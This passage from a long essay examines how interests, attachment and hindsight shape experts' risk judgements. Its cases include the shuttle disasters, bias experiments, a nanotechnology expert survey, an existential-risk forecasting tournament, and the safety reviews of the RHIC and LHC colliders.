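The board's main new finding was that the pattern could recur after NASA had replaced the people involved. The 1986 commission had concentrated on bad decisions and poor communication, and NASA had moved or retired the managers responsible. Seventeen years later, different managers made much the same mistake with a different part. The board attributed this to the whole organisation, including budgets set by Congress and the White House and safety offices funded by the programmes they checked. Replacing overconfident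 individuals is unlikely to help much if their positions encourage the error. But the board's agreement with Vaughan does not independently confirm her theory, because she worked on its staff and helped write its report.

### Warnings that came true

The shuttle's engineers did not know which of its many faults would matter, whereas anyone who reads about the O-rings today does. The Aerospace Corporation warns in a safety presentation (2026) that people confuse outcomes with decisions, because in hindsight they have facts that nobody had at the time. Vaughan likewise writes that the erosion and the foam became clear danger signals only in retrospect.

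Accident investigators also see an unrepresentative set of warnings. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 launches end in disaster. Engineers had warned against nine of those ten, but also against 190 of the 990 launches that went well. Investigators who study the ten disasters will find an ignored warning in nine of them and may conclude that the managers were reckless. Yet only 9 of the 199 warnings, fewer than 1 in 20, were followed by a disaster. The managers would still have been wrong to dismiss the warnings, because a launch with a warning was about 36 times as likely to end in disaster as one without. But a manager who had overruled ten warnings without harm would find that hard to believe.

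Tinsley writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many and perhaps most man-made disasters follow near misses. This claim has the same problem. Even if every disaster followed a near miss, working out how often near misses lead to disaster would also require counting the ones that didn't.

Feynman's study of the main engines comes close to such a case, because he chose to examine them even though they had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. He found the same gradual loosening of standards. Under the original rule, NASA could approve a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds, the earliest point at which anyone had found a crack, which eliminated the twofold margin. Some people then defended the limit by counting only a broken blade as a failure.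 No engine ever destroyed a shuttle, but if one had, investigators would probably have treated this history as an obvious prelude to disaster. NASA may have been lucky, or its engineers may have solved the problem in time, as Feynman thought possible.

Inquiries also leave out cases of good judgement. The cracked fuel duct might have destroyed a shuttle, but NASA grounded the fleet and repaired the duct, so no commission praised the engineers who had recognised the danger. Anyone who learns about NASA only from its two disasters will therefore underestimate how well its staff judged risk.

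Investigators' ideas about causes also affect what accident reports conclude. A NASA history (2006) compares the official reports on the agency's three fatal accidents. The report on the Apollo launch-pad fire of 1967 blamed poor engineering practice alone, while the *Challenger* commission added secondary causes. The *Columbia* board went further and blamed the organisation. The accidents may have differed in this way, but investigators in 1967 were also less likely to look for organisational causes.

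Dillon and Tinsley's experiment avoids most of these difficulties because they varied the outcome of the manager's decisions themselves and included near misses and successes that an inquiry would never have examined. The experiment lacks the pressure of a real launch, but its evidence that people treat luck as good management does not depend on knowing which shuttle would fail.

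## Interests, attachment and differences between groups of experts

NASA's managers had a programme to protect when they judged the shuttle's faults. Most scientists who assess the risks of their own experiments also have something to protect, such as a grant, a career or a theory. This can tempt them to take risks they know are too high, a problem called moral hazard. It can also change what they believe about the risk, even when they are trying to be honest.

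### How an honest judgement shifts

The economist Michelle Baddeley (2017) writes in *Experts in policy land* that experts may check for mistakes more carefully when their first findings conflict with what they already think.

Suppose 100 scientists each calculate the chance of an accident, and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Sixty get it right, 20 make a slip that gives 1 in 100, and 20 make a slip that gives 1 in 10,000. They all hope the experiment can go ahead. Those who got 1 in 100 are alarmed, so they recheck their work and correct the slip. Those who got 1 in 10,000 see no reason to recheck. Although no one has lied and every correction was right, 80 scientists now have the right answer, 20 have an answer that is ten times too low, and none has one that is too high.

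The best evidence that a stake shifts judgement comes from experiments on legal disputes, because the experimenters can assign the stakes at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as opponents in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that the other had read them. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded. Students earned money or course credit if they came close to the real figure, $30,560, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

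In the 26 pairs who negotiated without further instructions, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the drivers', a gap of more than two thirds of the award. Participants were assigned their roles at random, so the two sides can't have differed much in knowledge or character, and they had held those roles only for as long as it took to read the file.

In an earlier version of the experiment, some participants learned their role before reading the evidence and others learned it afterwards. About 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles from the start, compared with 6% when they learned them later. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed this work and concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and found the same effect, but it was substantially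 smaller. A scientist who assesses her own experiment is like the participants who knew their roles from the start, because she usually wanted to do the experiment before she looked at the evidence on its safety.

Warning people about the bias did not reduce it. Participants who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues had more success by asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

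These were students with a small stake in an invented dispute, but professionals seem to make the same error. Stark and Milyavsky, in *The Role of Need for Cognitive Closure*, cite earlier research in which both practising lawyers and law students were overconfident on average when they represented one side. Auditors are more like scientists than lawyers are, because their job is to be impartial. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half that another company had. The first group was about 30% more likely to decide that the company's accounts complied with the rules.

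None of these auditors stood to gain anything, so a real client might influence them more, but a real auditor can also lose her licence for approving false accounts. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* offers an explanation that does not depend on money. An auditor who has argued that a client should keep using her firm will find those arguments easier to remember when she later judges whether the client can stay in business. Likewise, a scientist who has written three grant applications for an experiment has rehearsed the case for it many times and may never have rehearsed the case against it.

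Ambiguity probably matters too. People can honestly disagree about a lawsuit or a doubtful set of accounts, but they have little room to disagree about the weight of a sample. Estimating the chance that an unprecedented experiment will go wrong is more like judging a lawsuit than weighing a sample.

### Liking an activity

People can also become attached to an activity because they enjoy or admire it. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging something by whether it feels good or bad. People who like nuclear power tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite. There is no good reason for this pattern. If anything, activities with high risks should tend to have high benefits, since people would have given up the ones that didn't.

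In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues ran an experiment in which they told people about either the risks or the benefits of a technology, but not both. People who read that its benefits were high tended to rate its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks.

Slovic and colleagues also studied members of the British Toxicology Society, who assess the dangers of chemicals for a living. The toxicologists quickly rated 30 items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, from bad to good. They then judged the risk of a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Nearly every item should have received a low risk rating, whatever the toxicologists felt about it. But 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to give higher risk ratings to the items they liked less, with a median correlation of −0.5 between the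 two ratings.

A toxicologist has good reason to dislike benzene, which causes cancer, so her feelings about it partly reflect what she knows. Because the dose was tiny, that knowledge is a weaker explanation of the risk ratings, but it can't be ruled out. The study also didn't compare the ratings with the true risks, so we can't tell from it whether the toxicologists overestimated the risks of chemicals they disliked or underestimated the risks of those they liked.

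Anthropologists have seen a similar attachment in laboratories that make nanomaterials, materials engineered at the scale of atoms and molecules. For *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017), Johansson spent two years at universities in Sweden and California and interviewed 74 scientists who worked on such materials and 29 toxicologists who studied their effects. The scientists who developed the materials spoke of them with affection and played down their risks. The toxicologists stressed how unpredictable the materials were and thought some might be highly dangerous. Despite these different beliefs, both groups had the same standards for safe conduct in the laboratory.

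The developers' laboratory routine may encourage their view. They work in cleanrooms, where every day they cover themselves from head to foot to protect nanomaterials from the dirt people bring in, rather than to protect themselves from the nanomaterials.

Excitement can have the same effect as affection. Johnson recounts that the physicist Robert Serber watched the first atomic explosion without eye protection and risked going blind. Ernest Lawrence had planned to watch from his car, behind the windscreen, but got out at the last moment. Moral hazard can't explain this behaviour, because both men were endangering themselves. But they may not have misjudged the danger. Serber found the sight breathtaking and may have thought it worth the risk.

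### Belief in one's own objectivity

Scientists who think only other people are biased will see little need for an outside check. The psychologist Coosje Veldkamp and colleagues asked scientists and highly educated non-scientists to rate both groups for objectivity, rationality, integrity and other virtues. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Think They're More Rational Than Other People*, both groups rated scientists higher on every measure, but the scientists saw a larger difference than the non-scientists.

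The scientists could be right, since they know more scientists. But some other ratings look more like group loyalty. Established scientists rated established scientists more highly than those earlier in their careers, and female scientists gave higher ratings to women in research. The participants chose to take part, so they may not have been typical.

In a much larger survey, published in 2024 by Amanda Lindkvist and colleagues, 11,050 researchers in Sweden compared their own research practice with that of others in their field. About 44% thought they followed good practice better than their colleagues did, about 1% thought they did worse, and the rest saw no difference. More researchers also rated their own field above others (about 29%) than below them (8%).

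As with comparisons of accident risk, the 44% could all be right if a few researchers cut a great many corners. But those researchers should then have said they were worse, and almost nobody did. They may not have answered the survey, may not have wanted to admit it, or may not have realised it.

These surveys measured beliefs about honesty and good practice, and a researcher who is scrupulous about both can still misjudge a danger. The surveys are still relevant to Johnson's case because scientists who think their methods already protect them from bias will probably resist having someone else check their estimates. Johnson cites an anthropologist's study of high-energy physicists, who tended to believe that culture did not influence their scientific work. Veldkamp suspects that some scientists agree with measures against bias but think only other people need them, like the students who expected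 only their opponents to be biased.

### The nanotechnology survey

The most detailed comparison of people who create a hazard with people who study or regulate it concerns nanomaterials. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) analysed an online survey of 404 experts in the United States and Canada, conducted between June and November 2010. Of these experts, 180 were scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials, 121 studied the materials' effects on health and the environment, and 103 worked for agencies that assess or regulate such risks.

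| | Developers | Safety scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greatly exceed risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Benefits somewhat or greatly exceed risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know or not sure | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Men | 89% | 60% | 65% |
| Trained in physical sciences only | 85% | 14% | 6% |
| Response rate | 16% | 33% | 32% |

The developers were the most favourable to nanotechnology and the least likely to say that they didn't know. But these answers combine judgements about benefits and risks. An engineer who expects a cure for cancer could think that the benefits greatly exceed the risks and still think that the risks are serious.

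The experts therefore also rated the risk of 14 situations, from "almost no risk" to "high risk". Developers gave the lowest average rating in every case and regulators the highest. The differences were small, but they were statistically significant in nine of the 14 situations. The groups largely agreed about which situations were riskier than others, and all three rated computer chips made with nanomaterials as the least risky. They disagreed most about people who handle nanomaterials at work, who would include many of the developers.

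The three groups of experts did not differ significantly in their ratings of ten other hazards, including nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines. Relative to those ratings, developers saw less risk in nanotechnology and regulators saw more. The disagreement must therefore have been about nanotechnology itself rather than technology in general. The cause could have been the developers' attachment to their work or their knowledge of it.

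Two other answers are harder to explain by knowledge alone. On a four-point scale of agreement, developers averaged 3.5 for the statement that nanomaterials offer benefits that the same materials don't offer in bulk, but only 2.9 for the statement that they pose new risks. The gap was 0.6 points for developers, compared with less than 0.2 for the safety scientists and the regulators. Beaudrie and colleagues see this as a sign of optimism. The gap is better evidence of optimism than the differences between groups are, because the same people gave both answers. If making a particle smaller gives it useful new properties, it could also give it harmful ones, but the two answers don't contradict each other, since a new property can be useful without being dangerous.

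Beaudrie and colleagues tested whether the groups differed because of who was in them. Group membership explained only about 4% of the variation in risk ratings. After they allowed for sex, education and the year of a person's last degree, safety scientists no longer differed significantly from developers. After they also allowed for discipline and employer, neither did regulators. The best predictor was how risky a person thought other technologies were. Experts who thought the risks were new and uncertain, or who favoured precaution, also gave higher ratings.

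This does not rule out bias among the developers. About 97% of the regulators worked for a government, compared with 8% of the developers, so the survey included few people who could help separate the effect of the job from that of the employer. Also, if attachment to nanotechnology leads someone to think that its risks are nothing new, controlling for that opinion will hide part of the attachment's effect.

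The developers' low response rate is a further reason for caution. Beaudrie and colleagues attribute it to out-of-date addresses, but enthusiasts may also have been more willing to answer. Like the other two groups, the developers on average thought existing regulation was inadequate and favoured a precautionary approach, although they favoured it least, so they were not simply defending their work against control.

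### Employers and disciplines

Surveys about other hazards show similar patterns. In 1993, Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories or as business consultants. Johansson and Boholm cite a similar study in which experts' views of the risks of smoking depended on whether they worked for government agencies, the tobacco industry or independent institutes.

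Slovic and colleagues found that industry toxicologists thought chemicals less dangerous than university and government toxicologists did. The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident that animal tests are a good guide to effects on people. But many of them came to doubt that such tests were valid when the question mentioned one in which a chemical had caused cancer. This change is more revealing than the difference between employers because it suggests that the toxicologists judged a method partly by its result. They may have had scientific reasons, since animals in cancer tests often receive far larger doses than people do. A fairer survey question would ask the same toxicologists about a test in which an equally large dose had caused no cancer.

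Employers can also affect what scientists are willing to say. In 1957 Samuel Goudsmit, who headed the physics department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, wrote that he would bar anyone whose temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit" from using its particle accelerator, however good a physicist they were. Johnson infers that a physicist there could expect to damage his career by taking the possibility of any catastrophe seriously. This inference is a guess, because Goudsmit was not writing about safety. But if staff do keep quiet for such reasons, surveys will make them look more complacent than they are.

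### Why groups may disagree

If developers think a material is safer than regulators do, the developers may be too relaxed, the regulators may be too worried, or both may be wrong. Even if the developers are wrong, their interests may not be the cause. There are at least three other possibilities:

- **Self-selection.** People who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to make a career of developing it.
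- **Knowledge.** A chemist knows how firmly a particle is fixed inside a product, and a toxicologist knows what the particle does inside a lung. Each may be missing something that the other knows.
- **Role.** A regulator who approves a harmful product may have to answer for it in public, whereas few people will notice if she delays a useful one. A developer has the opposite incentive. Either may come to pay more attention to the evidence that matters for the job.

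Self-selection can produce a large difference between groups of experts without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that the true chance of some harm is 2%. Half of a class of students think it is 1%, and the other half think it is 3%, so the class is right on average. Four fifths of the students who think it is 1% become developers, and the rest become safety scientists. Those proportions are reversed among the students who think it is 3%. A survey would then find an average estimate of 1.4% among the developers and 2.6% among the safety scientists, although no one's job had influenced their opinion.

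Even if self-selection explains the whole difference between developers and safety scientists, it isn't safe to rely on the developers, because their average estimate is still too low and they decide whether to go ahead. A critic can therefore accept this explanation and still want an outside check. But the safety scientists' average is equally far from the truth, so letting them decide instead would replace one error with another.

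Comparisons between experts and the public are also hard to interpret. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine such studies and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. In the best-known early study, only 15 experts, including a lawyer and an economist, rated 30 hazards ranging from nuclear power to mountain climbing, and nobody is an expert on all of these. In later studies, experts and laypeople often differed in sex, education or other characteristics linked to opinions about risk. If most of the experts are men, and men tend to rate risks lower, a researcher may mistake a difference between men and women for an effect of expertise.

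Rowe and Wright's criticism weakens arguments both for and against trusting experts' judgments of risk. Sunstein used a comparison between the Environmental Protection Agency's experts and the public to support leaving decisions to experts, but it showed only that the two groups had different priorities. Similarly, the fact that nuclear engineers fear radiation less than their neighbours do does not show that the engineers underestimate the risk, because the neighbours may be wrong.

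To show that a stake causes an error, researchers need a different kind of evidence. They can assign the stake at random, as Babcock and colleagues did, or question people before and after a change of employer, although people may move because their opinions have already changed. They can also compare estimates with what happened later. This last test is hard to apply to Beaudrie and colleagues' ratings, because there is no agreed number of illnesses that would prove "slight risk" wrong.

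### A tournament on catastrophic risks

In one comparison, specialists in threats to humanity gave higher estimates of the risk than generalists did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 80 specialists debated these threats with 89 "superforecasters", generalists who had predicted short-term events unusually well.

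The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them with others in their own group, joined a team that included both groups, and finally saw other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The table gives the median estimates for the years up to 2100. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the pandemic figures come from Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

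| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 6% | 1% |
| A genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 10% | 4% |
| Any other pathogen does so | 8% | 4% |

This is the opposite of what the nanotechnology survey might suggest, but the same explanations could account for it. People who think a catastrophe is likely have more reason to study catastrophes, and their work seems more important if the danger is real. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider preventing human extinction a priority. The specialists may also have known more. They were judging threats to the whole world, not the safety of their own experiments,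 so the tournament doesn't refute the claim that scientists underrate the dangers of their own work. It does count against the idea that specialists generally play down the dangers in their field.

Participants could win money for persuading others, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

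Three years later, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters underestimated it more. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

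On climate technology, the specialists did worse than the superforecasters. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In each of these cases, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Being closer to a subject therefore did not make their forecasts reliably better or worse.

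These results can't settle which group was right about extinction. Participants who did well on the short-term questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the long-term risks than those who did badly. So far, then, we can tell little about how much to trust someone's forecast for 2100 from the accuracy of their forecasts for 2024.

### The physicists who dismissed fission

Johnson's stories about nuclear physics show how attached eminent scientists can be to a belief. Fermi dismissed Ida Noddack's suggestion that uranium might split. His colleague Edward Teller said that Fermi claimed to know some things about physics by "formidable intuition". Otto Frisch thought fission was impossible and at first refused to believe the arguments of his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner.

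After physicists accepted fission, many of them still doubted that it could cause a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who had first proposed a nuclear chain reaction, recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought they should play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought they should assume it would happen and take precautions. They had much the same evidence but disagreed about which mistake would be worse. Fermi's caution is normal in science, where claiming a discovery too early is embarrassing, but it is the wrong kind of caution when the discovery might be dangerous.

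Niels Bohr is perhaps the best example of a scientist whose belief about a risk was convenient for him. He strongly opposed secrecy in physics, even when colleagues warned him that Nazi Germany might use published results to build a bomb. He also insisted that physicists would never succeed in producing nuclear energy, in which case secrecy would have been pointless. His dislike of secrecy may have made him more willing to believe a bomb was impossible. But he also had technical reasons for doubt, since separating enough uranium-235 looked impractical at the time.

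Johnson attributes these episodes to a preference for believing that nuclear physics was safe. Other motives fit at least as well. In 1934, Fermi thought he had created elements heavier than uranium, and Noddack's suggestion cast doubt on that result. If attachment misled him, it was probably to his own discovery, since hardly anyone was thinking about nuclear weapons then. Frisch quickly changed his mind and worked out the physics of fission with Meitner, which he would have been slower to do if he had wanted to believe that nuclear physics was safe.

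The larger problem is that Johnson chose these stories because the physicists turned out to be wrong, so they don't show how often physicists were right to dismiss a surprising suggestion. Case histories of accidents have the same problem. Even an accurate count of mistakes would not show that self-interest caused them. A historian would also have to find out whether physicists were quicker to dismiss suggestions that threatened their work than equally surprising ones that would have helped it.

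## Calculations that rule out catastrophe

Physicists who want to know whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth have no earlier accidents to count, so they have to calculate the risk from theory and astronomical observations. The answer is sometimes less than one in a billion. But scientists make mistakes far more often than once in a billion arguments, so the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter much more than the calculated risk.

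### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for someone who reads a safety report. Suppose the report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

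- P(X) is the probability of the catastrophe, which is what the reader wants to know.
- P(X|A) is its probability if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the probability that it is unsound. They add up to 1.
- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Suppose the argument looks so solid that the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. She thinks a catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is unsound, and puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. The risk from an unsound argument is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The risk if the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of 1 in a billion. It would hardly change if the report had said 1 in a trillion,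 because almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The result depends heavily on the reader's two guesses. In every row of this table, the report's own figure is 1 in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
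| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The second guess, how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument is wrong, is harder to make. An experiment can be safe even when a physicist's argument for its safety contains a mistake. The reader then has to estimate the risk without the argument, and for an unprecedented experiment she may have very little idea what it is.

A mistake in the report could mean that the risk is either lower or higher than its figure, but a risk of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion, and it can rise by far more. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't rule out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They reason that no one knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders are a harder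 case because physicists have described ways one might end the world, though each requires several unlikely things to be true.

### How often arguments fail

No one has counted the errors in safety reports, so Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other kinds of work. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database. The researchers who counted the retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.

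These figures give only a rough idea of how often a physicist's safety argument would fail. The retraction rate is probably too low, because a paper can be wrong and never be retracted. The 11% figure is too high, because most of those errors came from rounding or copying and many would not have changed a conclusion. Ord and colleagues also accept that physics may have fewer errors than other fields.

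In 2007, a magnet burst during a test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Fermilab, an American laboratory, had built it for CERN's new accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) quotes Fermilab's director, who was "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews had missed it too. This is only one case, but it shows that several rounds of expert checking can overlook an elementary mistake.

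Checking the arithmetic removes only one of the three kinds of error that Ord and colleagues distinguish: mistakes in calculation, a model that leaves something out, and a wrong theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which produces additional heat, so rechecking his arithmetic would not have corrected his answer. Published error margins are often too narrow for a similar reason.

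### The 1999 assurances

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, collides gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. In 1999, the year before it started, readers of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not. He added that it might produce "strangelets", but he thought a disaster implausible.

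Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains strange quarks. If one were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract atomic nuclei, which are positive, and might convert them into more strange matter. Over years or decades it might turn the Earth into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that a disaster would require four unlikely things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, those lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collisions would have to be able to make them. The reviewers thought theory alone ruled this out. They also pointed to the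 Moon, which cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have struck for billions of years without converting it into strange matter.

In a separate assessment at about the same time, three physicists connected with CERN found a gap in the argument about the Moon (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*). RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest. But a cosmic ray hits the Moon from one side, so any strangelet it made would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it could settle.

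Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, since some of these collisions are nearly head-on. Any slow strangelets from such collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this rate, they calculated that RHIC's chance of making a dangerous strangelet was at most 1 in 500 million per year.

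Jaffe and colleagues in turn pointed out a gap in this argument. A strangelet might decay too soon to reach a star but still last long enough to do harm on Earth. Both gaps would apply if strangelets were short-lived and emerged only at rest from collisions between very heavy nuclei. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed further gaps but stressed that they did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

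None of these reviewers was wholly detached. According to Johnson, the judge Richard Posner noted that all four members of the Brookhaven panel either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted the results for their own work. A delay at RHIC might also have delayed a similar experiment that CERN was planning. While the panel was at work, Robert Jaffe called the safety question "absurd" and said the director had to take it seriously to protect the laboratory's reputation.

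### Kent's criticism

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought both groups had misinterpreted their own numbers. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) begins with the difference between a bound and an estimate. The Moon's survival can set an upper bound on a risk, but the true risk may be far lower, or even zero. Someone who relies on the bound alone, though, has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were that high.

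Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the largest number of expected deaths it allowed. The table covers RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

| Source of the bound | Highest risk allowed | Highest number of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most cautious assumptions, first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions, revised version | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
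| Supernovae, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, least cautious assumptions, revised version | 1 in 50 billion | About 0.1 |

The first version of the Brookhaven panel's report described the bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, let alone 600,000. He also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the yearly risk of killing a handful of people at 1 in a million. A rule equally strict about expected deaths would limit the risk of killing everyone to about 1 in a million billion per year.

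Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply a bound by the world's population. His objection would have been fair if Kent had presented the 120 deaths as a forecast, but Kent was asking only whether the bound was reassuring without theoretical arguments to support it.

Dar and colleagues had also written that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their calculation doesn't support this. A risk of 1 in 500 million every year would add up to about a 63% chance of disaster over 500 million years. The argument from the Moon has a similar weakness. At a risk equal to the panel's bound, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times as high.

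After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel removed the word "comfortable", refined its calculations and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It also explained that it relied mainly on theory. By then the public had heard the original assurances, and opponents had gone to court without success. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new authorisation based on the revised review, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.

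The reviewers' mistakes were mostly about risk rather than particle physics, and they made RHIC look safer than the calculations had shown. This fits the idea that people check alarming results more carefully than welcome ones. But the published version of Kent's article contained an error that favored his own case, doubling the panel's highest bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Johnson repeated the wrong figure in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), and Kent corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson asked about it. The error made little difference to the argument, but it lasted more than ten years even though both Kent and Johnson were looking for errors in other people's work.

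### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 1999, physicists also said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. They relied on the standard theory of gravity, in which the force between two particles is far too weak to make one. In 2001, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, then under construction, might be able to make microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions that we don't notice. These dimensions are speculative, so the 1999 prediction may still be right, but the physicists had been too sure of it.

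A panel appointed by CERN's management reported in 2003 that black holes from the LHC would be harmless because they would evaporate almost immediately. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, but no one had observed this radiation. In 2004, a pioneer of this theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned more work, which appeared in 2008, shortly before the LHC started.

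Johnson thinks this sequence of confident conclusions, each followed by a new justification, could be a sign that the researchers were working towards a fixed result. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist and one of the 2008 reviewers, who told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". In the same interview, Ellis said the argument from cosmic rays always settled the matter and that the public was entitled to see CERN demonstrate it. So he may have called the conclusion foregone because he already knew a good argument for it, rather than because he would have accepted a bad one.

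*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) describes the 2003 panel as independent experts, but the 2008 review itself had close ties to CERN. Four of its five authors gave CERN's theory division as their address, and the fifth worked at a Russian institute. Its conclusions on black holes rested on a longer study by Steven Giddings, of the University of California, and Michelangelo Mangano, of CERN. Mangano was also one of the five reviewers, so he was helping to judge his own work. Johnson adds that Giddings was expecting to take up a visiting position at CERN.

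These ties are a good reason not to accept the conclusion on trust, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. Its authors published every step, so other physicists can check it.

### The physicists' case

The basic argument is that collisions as energetic as the LHC's already happen in nature and have not destroyed the Earth. According to Ellis and colleagues, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed, which equals about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, which is much larger, has been hit by the equivalent of about a billion programmes.

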